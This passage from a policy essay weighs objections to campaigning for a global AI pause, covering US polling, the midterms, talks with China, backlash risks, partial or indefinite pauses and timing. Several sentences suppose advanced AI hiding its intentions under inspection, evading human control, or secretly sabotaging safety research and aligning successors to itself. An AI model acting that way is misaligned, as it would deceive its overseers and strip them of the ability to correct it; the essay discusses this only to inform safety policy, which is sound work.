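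A nuclear phase-out also differs from an AI pause in speed and scale. Germany took twelve years to close its reactors, and a closed reactor is hard to reopen, whereas a company could quickly put idle chips back to work. In 2024 one defender of the comparison pointed out that OpenAI was valued at about $80 billion, similar to Siemens, which had built German reactors. AI companies are now worth far more. Campaigners also chose these cases because they succeeded, so the cases don't show how often an industry survives equally strong opposition. They make it unreasonable to put America's political will to pause at nearly zero, but they give little reason to raise an estimate of China's will or of whether a pause could be verified.

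### What American voters want

Most Americans support a pause when asked about it on its own. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a survey of 1,509 US adults in July and August 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The question described a "temporary pause" on building AI that beats people at most tasks, lasting until the rules were stricter, and attributed the idea to "some experts". The pause was favoured by 67% of respondents and opposed by 16%, with 17% unsure. About 36% of the whole sample strongly favoured it.

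The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, published a similar result. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn and found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many respondents must have endorsed both a halt and a policy under which development continues. Support for a pause in such a survey may reflect little more than a wish for caution.

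*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the polling and research group AI Policy Institute, reports a poll that made people choose between options that included a ban. The poll surveyed 1,007 likely voters, recruited from online panels, in June 2026 and had a margin of error of 4.2 points. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems, until further research had proved it safe. That is close to what PauseAI wants, except that the question didn't mention other countries.

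| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| Temporary ban or required guardrails | 66% to 21% for guardrails |
| Required guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% for guardrails |

The pollsters concluded that people who chose the ban over no regulation were mostly rejecting the lack of rules. The drop from 63% to 21% supports this conclusion and suggests that polls showing two-thirds in favour of a pause greatly overstate how many people would prefer one to ordinary regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

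However, the guardrails option, as worded in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), would require companies to prevent their most advanced models from evading human control. Most people who want a pause think nobody knows how to do that for superintelligence. If they are right, a government that strictly enforced this rule would eventually have to stop the companies anyway. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", which amounts to a conditional pause. That question included no opposing argument, so the 82% is probably too high, but it is consistent with the public accepting a halt more readily as the result of a safety rule than as a policy in itself.

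Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported a poll in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported another in which about two-thirds of voters backed Sanders and Casar's bill. The bill would impose a unilateral pause, so support for it is not quite support for a global one.

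Americans are less enthusiastic about working with other countries. The AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should develop shared safety standards with them, and gave an argument for each side. Overall, 55% said yes and 26% said no, but among Republicans the figures were 49% and 33%. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported an even closer split in a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, with 51% wanting to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanting the United States to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. Neither poll described a deal in which China also stops. The AI Policy Institute's question included a warning that China might continue without restrictions, which a global pause is meant to prevent.

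Voters can worry about losing the AI race to China and still support strict rules, since they may think the race is too dangerous to run. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) by TechNet, a technology industry group, found that 69% of 1,978 registered voters would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. But in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, reported in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead as a result.

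Public opinion also gives politicians some room to act. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. But people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a treaty, and many voters don't expect anyone to stop it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 67% thought that superhuman AI would be developed and only 23% thought that something would prevent it. Campaigners may find it easier to persuade people that a pause is good than that asking for one is worth their time.

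### The midterms and the talks with China

In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. A month before the vote, Ortutay and Sanders reported that AI data centres had become a prominent issue in major races. Complaints about data centres could lead to a lot of regulation without a pause, since a company can pay for its own power and still train a larger model.

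The result is weak evidence of what voters want done about AI. In Labow's September survey, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

Any new law on AI will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A treaty is harder, because only the president can negotiate one, and two-thirds of the Senate has to approve it. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so until then the election improves the chances of domestic regulation much more than those of a binding global pause.

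Trump opposes an AI slowdown, but he has been willing to talk to China about AI, and discussed it with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026.

Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement doesn't limit research, and their militaries could follow it while building much more capable systems.

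These contacts weaken the claim that the two governments could never agree on any limit to AI. But they don't show that either would accept a pause, because the 2024 understanding doesn't stop a training run or let one country inspect the other's data centres.

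## The objection that campaigning brings backlash or a badly designed pause

A campaign can change policy and still leave the world worse off. This concern differs from the objection that a pause is politically out of reach, which implies that campaigning would achieve little. In terms of the sum above, the concern is that a campaign raises Δb, the chance of a bad pause, or lowers F, the campaign's effect on the fallback plan. Governments might pause only some developers, companies might put their effort into looking safe, AI might become a partisan issue, or a temporary pause might never end. Each of these outcomes requires several things to go wrong in turn, so it would be avoided if any one of them didn't happen.

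### A pause that binds only some developers

Suppose a campaign pressures a government to act on AI, and the government does whatever it can do quickly and alone. The developers it controls slow down while the others keep going. Dangerous AI then arrives at about the same time, but less careful people build it.

In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky's ideal pause would cover more capable models, the chips used to train them and the algorithms that make training cheaper. He thought campaigning now might produce only part of it. Researchers might move to countries that had not paused. Governments might ban large training runs but let chips and algorithms improve, so that AI would advance extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Or the rules might have so many loopholes that only people worried about the risks would obey them.

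Voters might also prefer a pause that covers training but not hardware. One reader of Karnofsky's post expected the public to accept a pause on training, but not a halt to hardware that lasted more than ten years, more or less dismantled Nvidia and put many people out of work. Another replied that the damage would depend on the details. For example, governments could require chips that monitor their own use, and today's chipmakers might keep their lead by developing them.

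Karnofsky then assessed two hypothetical pauses, though he had little confidence in either judgement. He thought a US law against training runs above the level of the day's best models would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could convincingly limit the risk. He thought so even if enforcement started out weak, the law didn't cover hardware and there was no prospect of an international agreement, because the law would show other countries how seriously America took the threat. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty, hardware and algorithms kept improving, and the next president from the other party was likely to cancel it.

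Both of these pauses are unilateral, and neither covers hardware. They differ mainly in how long they would last and how many people would support them, and a campaign can affect both. Karnofsky's examples are therefore a good argument against accepting a quick executive order, but a weak one against building support for a law. Sanders and Casar's bill is closer to his good case than to his bad one. An executive order looks unlikely before January 2029, since Trump opposes a slowdown. Karnofsky himself thought at least someone should be campaigning, partly to learn which partial victories were likely.

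Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk for many years, supports agreements in which governments restrain their AI companies together, but opposes a slowdown by the United States alone while it is ahead. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and work on alignment when its systems become dangerous. If it slows down early, its rival catches up, and both countries may be afraid to stop when stopping matters most. Shulman compared this with nuclear weapons. He strongly supports treaties that shrink arsenals, but would not want NATO to destroy all its weapons and leave itself open to extortion by Russia and China.

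Shulman also told campaigners to consider what happens if they never get a global agreement. He warned against intermediate goals that make an agreement only slightly more likely but make failure much worse. Suppose a global pause is worth 100, and a unilateral pause that never leads to one is worth −40. Without the unilateral pause, the chance of a global one is 5%. If p is the chance with it, the unilateral pause is worthwhile only when:

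100p − 40(1 − p) > 100 × 0.05

This requires p to be above about 32%, so the unilateral pause would have to make a global one more than six times as likely. If the harm from a failed unilateral pause were 5 instead of 40, p would only need to exceed about 9.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who disagree about that harm also disagree about whether a country should go first.

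A commenter suggested three ways in which Shulman could be wrong about that harm. The other country might gain such a large lead that it had more time for safety than anyone had before. It might feel less hurried and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in its chips. Shulman thought the first two were possible but less likely than a tighter race. He saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to close, with most of the slowing coming early, when it would do less good. A country that relies on copying can catch up with a stationary leader but can't easily overtake it. This may somewhat reassure people who fear a less cooperative country getting there first, but it doesn't address Shulman's fear of a close race.

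Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, replied that she thinks of a pause as international. She personally believed that even a unilateral pause would be safer than none, because other countries would no longer have American research to imitate. She described PauseAI's call for individual countries to act now as a moral claim that everyone should stop advancing dangerous capabilities, whatever others do. But a legislator could reasonably read the call as a request for a national law.

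Campaigners can reduce this risk through what they ask for. Stop the AI Race wants a conditional promise from chief executives, which can't leave one careful company stopping alone. Ban RSI runs more of this risk because it wants Anthropic to go first.

Another reply is that a partial pause is simply a failure to get a pause. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ways a pause could go wrong, including exemptions for the military and cheating by some countries, one supporter of a pause answered that campaigners would then have failed, but that speeding up AI would still be riskier. The reply is fair as a matter of definition, but if a campaign for a global pause makes a harmful partial one more likely, that harm still counts against the campaign, even though nobody in it wanted the result.

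### Companies that work on looking safe

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objected to public pressure in the 2023 debate. He favoured a conditional pause and supported lobbying policymakers and arguing the case inside AI companies. But he expected a company under heavy public pressure to do whatever safety work looked best to outsiders, at the expense of the most useful alignment research, which is technical and hard to explain. At the extreme, compliance and public relations departments that did the minimum might replace safety teams. Shah thought the best alignment work happened inside the leading companies, so this effect alone was enough for him to oppose public campaigns for a pause.

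Shah also worried about how governments might respond to campaigning. Environmental campaigns have led politicians to ban plastic straws and oppose nuclear power, which he offered as possible examples of policies that look better than they are. He also imagined the public turning against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Lawmakers might then restrict it so heavily that companies switched to automated self-improvement, which he thought would be much worse for safety.

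Shah acknowledged that a successful campaign would have a huge advantage, because it would create more will to act. His evidence that companies would neglect real safety research was weak. He observed that they already chose some of their public statements with worried people in mind, but a company can do that without moving anyone off its safety team. Under pressure, it might even hire more safety researchers, and the gain could outweigh the distraction.

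The argument also depends on how useful the companies' alignment research is. Many campaigners think current methods won't control superintelligence, so they see little harm in companies neglecting them. Shah thinks the research matters a great deal, so he would consider its neglect a serious loss. This disagreement is about F. If distracting the companies reduced F by just 0.017 more in the earlier example, even the careful campaign would no longer be worth joining.

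Elmore had argued in the same debate that "Pause AI" was a "simple and clear ask that is hard to misinterpret in a harmful way". Shah thought Elmore drastically underestimated either people's ability to misunderstand messages or the harm that misunderstandings can do. He agreed that a blunt outside campaign can create pressure that insiders use to win a more careful policy, and that this had worked for other movements. But he thought it worked only when the right policy was fairly clear, which he didn't think was true of AI alignment.

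The experience of the British climate campaign Just Stop Oil suggests that people can widely misunderstand even a simple demand. The group, founded in 2022, wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, and it blocked traffic and disrupted sports events and museums to get attention. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports an online survey of 250 people from July 2023. The sample was not nationally representative, but 83% had heard of the group and only 17 people, or 7%, could describe its demand reasonably accurately, by mentioning new production rather than an immediate end to all fossil fuel use.

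Even the sympathetic *Guardian* mostly stopped explaining Just Stop Oil's demand. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 *Guardian* articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly, but in June 2023 only two of 34 did. Pause campaigns have so far relied mostly on marches and lobbying, so reporters may have less disruption to write about instead of the demand. But "pause AI" is at least as easy to misunderstand as "just stop oil", since PauseAI's proposal exempted narrow systems and most people probably wouldn't guess that.

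In *Memo*, Katja Grace (2026), who researches AI risk, proposes a campaign called Firebell that avoids some of this problem by not asking for a policy. Members would endorse a single statement that AI poses a dire threat to humanity and that this is an emergency. They would then publicize it however they liked, including by ringing bells across a city at night. Grace hopes that a fixed statement will keep the message from drifting. It probably would, but a warning that doesn't ask for a policy leaves politicians and companies free to choose the response, which makes Shah's worry harder to answer.

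### AI as a party issue

A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so the US would need support from both parties to join a global pause by treaty. A campaign could endanger that support by making AI important enough for the parties to take sides. If one party backed a pause, the other might reject it for that reason, and voters might follow their leaders. Shah similarly thought it was very hard to reach much of the public without becoming controversial, and that governments might then fail to pass measures they would have passed while few people were watching.

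Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants AI to become a much bigger issue. Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet see the issue as extremely important. He thinks politicians would act if the public cared that much, because they especially fear being blamed for a disaster after ignoring a warning. Both men expect a successful campaign to make people care more, but they disagree about whether politicians would then compete to act or block each other.

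Polls suggest that Democrats and Republicans are divided over some parts of a global pause and not others. In the survey that Labow reported, majorities in both parties said AI was developing too fast, though the share was 22 points higher among Democrats. The Fox News poll found the two parties on opposite sides about working with other countries, which is more worrying for campaigners. A campaign that talked mainly about treaties might therefore divide voters who agree that AI is moving too fast.

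None of these polls shows that campaigners caused the divisions. Republicans may distrust AI treaties because they distrust treaties in general. Single polls also can't show whether a gap is growing. The superintelligence statement's signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Nobel laureates, which is evidence that a call for prohibition can still attract support across party lines.

Once the parties do take sides, opponents can use a campaign to attack the party that shares its demand, as happened with Just Stop Oil. In mid-2023 Britain's Conservative government supported new oil and gas licences, and the Labour opposition promised to ban them. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Berglund and colleagues tracked YouGov polls and found that in May more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed one. By July more people opposed a ban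 than supported it, mostly because 2019 Conservative voters changed their minds. Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly the other way.

The researchers doubted that the protests had directly caused this shift, because so few people knew what the group wanted. They thought the government's arguments about energy security had probably done more. But the government used the group in those arguments, so the protests may have contributed by giving the government a convenient opponent. In the researchers' own 2023 survey, only 16% of people viewed the group favourably, with 33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservatives doing so.

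The damage to the policy didn't last. By February 2025 support for a ban had returned to roughly its May 2023 level, and the new Labour government had adopted the ban. Concern about climate change also barely moved. In the 2023 survey, 82% of people called it an important issue, including 74% of those who had voted Conservative in 2019. Berglund and colleagues concluded that the group hadn't turned the public or policymakers against climate policy, although the Conservatives had used the group to justify harsher protest laws.

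This is reassuring about public opinion but less so about a pause. Campaigners against oil licences needed one party to win one election, whereas campaigners for a global pause need a deal that both American parties will keep for years, since China has little reason to trust a promise that the next president might break.

### Radical groups and their moderate allies

Many people in AI safety fear that pause campaigners will harm everyone else in the field. Sociologists call a movement's more extreme groups its radical flank. These groups might make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

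The best experimental evidence comes from *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), which reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group. The researchers varied the first group's goals and tactics separately and kept the description of the second group the same. In the animal rights experiment, for example, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals, and it either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, threw animal blood and in some cases advocated violence.

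Participants liked the moderate group slightly more when the first group had used radical tactics:

| | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate group after reading about peaceful tactics | 5.01 | 69.31 |
| Support after reading about radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.15 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The experiments used different scales, but the effect was the same small size in both. Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by much more. In the animal rights experiment, that support fell by 0.95 points, about four times as much as support for the moderate group rose. Support for the movement's wider goals didn't measurably change.

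The result about goals matters more for AI, because pause campaigners mostly have a radical goal and peaceful tactics. Participants liked a group less when it had a radical goal, but that goal had no reliable effect on their support for the moderate group. If the findings carry over, PauseAI will do little to help or hurt support for a safety group that wants ordinary regulation. This counts against PauseAI US's hope that asking plainly for a pause will make milder measures easier to pass. It isn't decisive, because the researchers measured what the public thought of a group, while PauseAI US wants to change what lawmakers think of a policy.

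Simpson and colleagues pointed out that the design also favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to notice. Real voters may hear about them months apart and remember only that AI activists are strange. Opponents can also encourage people to treat the groups as one, as Shapps did with Labour and Just Stop Oil. The researchers thought this could shrink the benefit or even reverse it. Berglund and colleagues note that surveys around real protests have given the positive effect very little support.

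German newspapers provide a longer record. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight news outlets, four on the left and four on the right. They used a language model, checked against human coders, to rate attitudes to Fridays for Future, which organised authorised demonstrations. They then compared how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, and coverage of Fridays for Future itself affected those attitudes.

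When Last Generation had received more coverage in the previous 30 days, articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than that comparison predicted. So were comments on left-leaning sites, but comments on right-leaning sites were less favourable. Over longer periods the benefits disappeared, and the only clear effect was that comments on left-leaning sites were less favourable. After Last Generation's protests began, the odds of a more favourable comment on right-leaning sites fell by about 39%, though the researchers couldn't attribute that drop to the protests.

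People who comment on news sites are unusual, and editors choose what they react to. Still, Mayrhofer and colleagues found opposite reactions on the left and right, while Simpson and colleagues found that party made no difference. The study of German outlets suggests that such conflicts arise because experiments usually capture a first reaction to an unfamiliar group, whereas real audiences see the same activists many times and may get used to them. Most people have probably heard little about pause campaigns, so the experiments may be a better guide to first reactions and the newspaper study to later ones.

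Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects the idea that involving the public is very dangerous. She thinks some people picture the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken", with unpredictable results. The climate evidence mostly supports her. Three years of intense publicity for Just Stop Oil left public concern roughly where it was, and the effects on moderate groups were small or brief. If public opinion is this hard to move, a campaign is unlikely to cause either a disaster or the treaty campaigners hope for.

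This comparison is limited because the British public already had firm views about climate change when Just Stop Oil appeared, and those views were hard to shift. Views about AI are newer and, if Wiblin is right, people don't yet hold them very strongly. A campaign could therefore shift opinion about AI more, in either direction.

### A temporary pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett's contribution to the 2023 debate, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, concerned the risk that a campaign succeeds too well. He put the chance of a very long pause at between 10% and 50%, defining such a pause as legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with leaving developers alone. He thought effective altruists could make this more likely by pushing for a generic pause.

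Governments could ban AI outright, regulate it so heavily that nobody could build it, or keep extending a temporary pause. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months, but it became part of the plan to close every reactor. Barnett expected the same with AI because he knew of no way to prove a system safe. An advanced AI might hide its intentions even under close inspection, so a rule requiring proof might keep the pause going for decades. Others, such as workers who feared for their jobs, could also take over the cause. The longer the pause lasted, the more politicians would fear the sudden jump in AI's abilities when it ended.

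Some of Barnett's historical examples were temporary, while others have lasted. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, and the 2014 US moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous also ended. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning and on editing inherited genes remain in force in much of the world. Barnett didn't choose these cases at random, so they can't show how often pauses become permanent. A lasting ban also isn't always a mistake. Few people want countries to resume nuclear tests above ground, for example.

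Public disgust with AI may be harder to reverse than a law, which can be written to expire. One reader of Karnofsky's post thought campaigners should stigmatise AI research, because a moral backlash could achieve almost everything regulation can, without the loopholes. Another reader agreed that this could work, but compared it with the tactics of anti-vaccine campaigners and expected AI to end up like nuclear power, with no way to undo the public's alarm.

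Barnett thought a very long pause would also be hard to enforce. He estimated that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase within roughly a decade. Algorithms were improving faster than hardware. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given result in computer vision halved every nine months, which would cut it about ten-thousandfold in ten years. Barnett concluded that keeping a pause for more than a few decades might require a global police state, though he said he was uncertain.

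Shah answered that governments could also ban AI research and hardware improvements, which seemed much easier than building a global police state. A pause supporter replying to Bostrom similarly argued that governments control nuclear and chemical weapons without totalitarian rule, and that large data centres are no harder to control right now. But Barnett was worried about the time when training no longer needs a large data centre.

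Barnett's two fears are in some tension, because the harder a pause is to enforce, the less likely it is to last forever. He recognised this, and thought that a long pause would either fail or need terrible methods, and that both possibilities counted against it. But a pause that fails after twenty years has still allowed twenty years of safety research, so someone who wants that time needn't worry much about its eventual collapse, and should worry more about a government that tries to prevent it by any means.

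Grace thinks there is little risk that AI would stay paused for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, future people won't forget about it. She doesn't see why today's society should take huge risks to stop future people from deciding for themselves. She thinks the harm from stopping too much AI would be very small compared with the harm from stopping too little.

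Nuclear power is a problem for the first part of her argument. As Barnett noted, American nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, even though people there still know how useful reactors are. But advanced AI would probably be far more tempting. Barnett thought that a country that broke a global pause might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as too long. Barnett's definition starts at ten years, while Grace means an extremely long time, so both could be right about the odds. They would still disagree about how bad a long delay would be. Barnett gives considerable weight to people alive today, some of whom might die waiting for cures that AI could have found. Grace considers even a long delay minor compared with the danger of going ahead.

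The supporter who replied to Bostrom said that a real global pause would last until the world agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. That condition is sensible for people who fear extinction, but it would let a few reluctant countries prolong the pause, which is close to what Barnett predicted. A pause that expired unless governments renewed it would reduce this danger, but it would also give companies a date to prepare for. They could spend the pause collecting chips and improving algorithms for the very fast restart that Karnofsky fears.

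## The objection that it is too early to ask

Some supporters of a global AI pause think campaigners should wait before asking for one. They expect a pause to do more good in a few years, and they fear that asking now would make a later request fail.

An AI safety researcher made this case briefly in 2025. The researcher had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, but in hindsight found it "a bit premature". They expected more solid evidence of misalignment within a few years, and thought AI might by then be able to do much of the safety research during a pause. In their view, calling for a pause sooner risked raising a false alarm and using up the political will that a later pause would need. The researcher had also signed open letters supporting an AI treaty and a Californian safety bill.

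### Why a pause might do more good later

Davidson's guess that a later pause could do ten times more good rests on the help that better AI would give. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues for a similar reason that slowing down matters most late in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Smarter systems can do more of the work on alignment and governance then, and haste is also more dangerous.

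Those systems may also be the hardest to trust. One of the group's own proposals would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This would delay when a model could sabotage that research or align its successor to itself. The best time for a late pause is therefore after AI has become very useful to safety researchers but before it can secretly undermine them. Nobody knows whether there will be such a period or how long it would last.

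A pause may also last only a limited time. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a leading developer stopped, a project with a tenth of its compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, expects progress to slow during a pause, and thinks a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years. If a pause can last only a few years, it seems wasteful to use it before AI can help.

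But the same arithmetic suggests that an early pause would last longer. Suppose a secret project has a tenth of the leading companies' compute. If the companies stop just before reaching dangerous AI, the project needs a tenfold improvement in algorithms to reach it, which takes a little over two years. If they stop when dangerous AI still requires ten times more compute than they have, the project needs a hundredfold improvement, which takes about four and a half years. The early pause gives safety researchers twice as long but leaves them with weaker tools. If Davidson's factor of ten is right, the late pause is still much better. If better AI only doubles the speed of safety research, the two pauses are about equally good.

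Carlsmith also offers a rough test of whether a year's delay is worthwhile. Delay postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence, which might prevent many deaths and other catastrophes. He puts the average person's yearly risk of death at about 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. He concludes that another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. An early pause could plausibly do that. People who want to wait therefore need to show both that a later pause would do more good and that pausing early, or asking early, makes the later pause less likely.

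### Political will as a stock and as a capacity

On one view, political will is a stock that campaigners use up. Shulman seems to have something like this in mind. He said he hadn't signed the 2023 letter because a willingness to pause would have much more impact later, and an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might give up the chance to pause when it mattered more. A commenter who cited him went further and said that society might get only one chance.

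The will to pause could run out in two ways. A campaign might fail, and politicians might later remember its warnings as a false alarm. Or it might succeed, and the public might feel cheated when nothing terrible happened. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky worried about the second possibility, that a partial pause might end because people felt its advocates had "cried wolf". This is a difficult problem for campaigners because a pause that prevents a disaster looks much like one that nobody needed. Governments could reduce the problem by saying beforehand what the pause is for, such as a certain amount of alignment research, so that people can judge it by something other than the absence of a disaster.

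In the other model, political will grows with use. Elmore thinks a pause would become more popular as more people became familiar with the idea, and she called the claim that society gets only one shot "asinine". A participant in the exchange with Davidson asked why there could be only one pause, since the first would leave behind inspectors, procedures and a precedent. Carlsmith also thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He prefers restrictions that apply again at each new level of capability.

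Covid restrictions are a mixed precedent. Katja Grace argued in 2026 that doing something once makes it much easier to do again. One reader doubted that governments were better prepared for a pandemic than in 2020, because opponents of the restrictions had had years to organise. Others replied that governments had learned how to produce vaccines very quickly, and that an AI pause would barely disturb most people's lives. The example suggests that a first attempt builds capacity only if people think it worked, so an early pause might make the next one easier or harder depending on how well it is run.

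An invented example shows how much depends on which model is right. Suppose that asking now has a 5% chance of producing a pause worth 60, while waiting has a 15% chance of producing one worth 100. Asking now and never again is worth 0.05 × 60 = 3, and waiting is worth 0.15 × 100 = 15. But campaigners who fail now can try again. If p is their chance of success the second time, asking twice beats waiting when:

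0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × p × 100 > 15

Asking twice is better than waiting only if p, the second request's chance of success, is above about 12.6%. If the first request has no effect on the second, p stays at 15% and asking twice is worth 17.25. If the first request uses up enough political will to reduce p to 12%, asking twice is worth 14.4 and campaigners should wait. If it builds support and raises p to 18%, asking twice is worth 20.1.

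The threshold also depends on the other assumptions:

| Assumption | Later chance needed for asking twice to beat waiting |
|---|---|
| Original example | 12.6% |
| An early pause is worth only 10 | 15.3% |
| An early pause makes a second one, also worth 100, 50% likely | 10.0% |
| There is a 50% chance that later is too late | 9.5% |

The second row uses Davidson's factor of ten. This raises the threshold above 15%, so an early request has to build some support to break even, because its success would replace a much better pause. The last row assumes an even chance that dangerous AI arrives before the second request, in which case campaigners should ask now even if doing so reduces their later chance of success by a third. Two people could therefore agree about how politics works and still disagree about whether to wait, because one expects dangerous AI within two years and the other expects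 it in fifteen.

### Grace's case for pausing soon

Grace listed four reasons people give for waiting and answered each with a competing claim she thought at least as likely to be true.

The first reason to wait is that a pause at the last possible moment would give safety researchers the most advanced AI to work with. Grace replied that nobody can stop AI development the instant they decide to, and that it would keep moving towards danger in the meantime. Some readers thought she underestimated how quickly a government can act. The United States had recently held back new AI models, and one reader thought it could get about 80% of the way to a domestic pause by telling the big companies to stop and settling the details later. The AI Futures Project also thinks the US government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation. However, holding back a release doesn't stop a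 company from developing the next model, and a US order doesn't bind China, so Grace's reply is much stronger for a global pause than for a national one.

The second reason is that "pausing credit" is limited, and an early pause would use it up. Grace thought that pausing now would greatly increase the chance of pausing again, partly because it would correct the belief that a pause is impossible, which is the only reason many people withhold support. But one reader thought there was about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely. This reader feared a pause that let China catch up, or one that powerful companies could fairly describe as doing little to reduce any immediate risk.

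The third reason is that the public might turn against AI safety if AI didn't seem dangerous during the pause, especially if the economy suffered. Grace expected the reverse, because she thought that people dislike AI but feel powerless to stop it, and that seeing governments control it would encourage them to demand more. The polls described earlier support the first part of her view, but they don't show how voters would react to a pause that made them worse off.

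The last reason is that today's models aren't dangerous yet. Grace answered that some already seem somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are, and that anyone who waits to be sure will start far too late. Alexander had raised much the same objection to the "surgical" pause.

One reader broadly agreed with these replies but didn't think they justified a strong conclusion, because "pause now" could mean many different things. That seems fair. Grace gives good reasons to doubt that waiting is safe, but whether to stop now also depends on who would have to stop and for how long.

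### Asking now for a later pause

When to campaign for a pause and when to begin one are separate choices. Elmore argues that "to get a pause at any time you have to start asking now", and considers it academic to debate exactly when the pause should begin. Davidson would rather pause later and hesitates to say "pause now", but he supports efforts to bring a pause closer because the world is very far from one and may well need it in two years.

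Treaties take years to negotiate, which favours starting a campaign early. Manheim pointed out in 2023 that nuclear arms talks between just two countries take years to begin and another three or four to produce a treaty. One of Grace's readers expected an AI agreement to need public support, detailed proposals, a failed round of negotiations and then another round, after which governments would set a start date two years away. If the process takes six years, anyone who wants a global pause in 2030 would have needed to start campaigning in 2024.

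Campaigners can ask now for a conditional pause, which would begin only once models showed specified dangerous abilities. Shah argued for this in detail in the 2023 debate. Regulators would test each model for abilities such as copying itself and surviving without human help. A developer might have to stop once its model could complete 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, and could continue only after giving good evidence that it had dealt with the risk. Shah thought that such a pause would give researchers better models to study and would probably last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to continue it. He also expected less opposition, since most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and companies wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing.

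*Coordinated Pausing* describes a pause that could start among the AI companies themselves. Whenever a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain research and development. Other developers would be told about the model and would also pause related work, so the first developer would not have to stop alone.

Manheim had proposed a pause starting in two years, but was willing to make it conditional. He thought the remaining warning signs were less than two years away, so Shah's version might stop companies sooner than his own. Another participant agreed that it made sense to pause at the latest point that was still fairly safe, but saw no reason to think that point was still ahead. A conditional pause turns that disagreement into one about particular tests.

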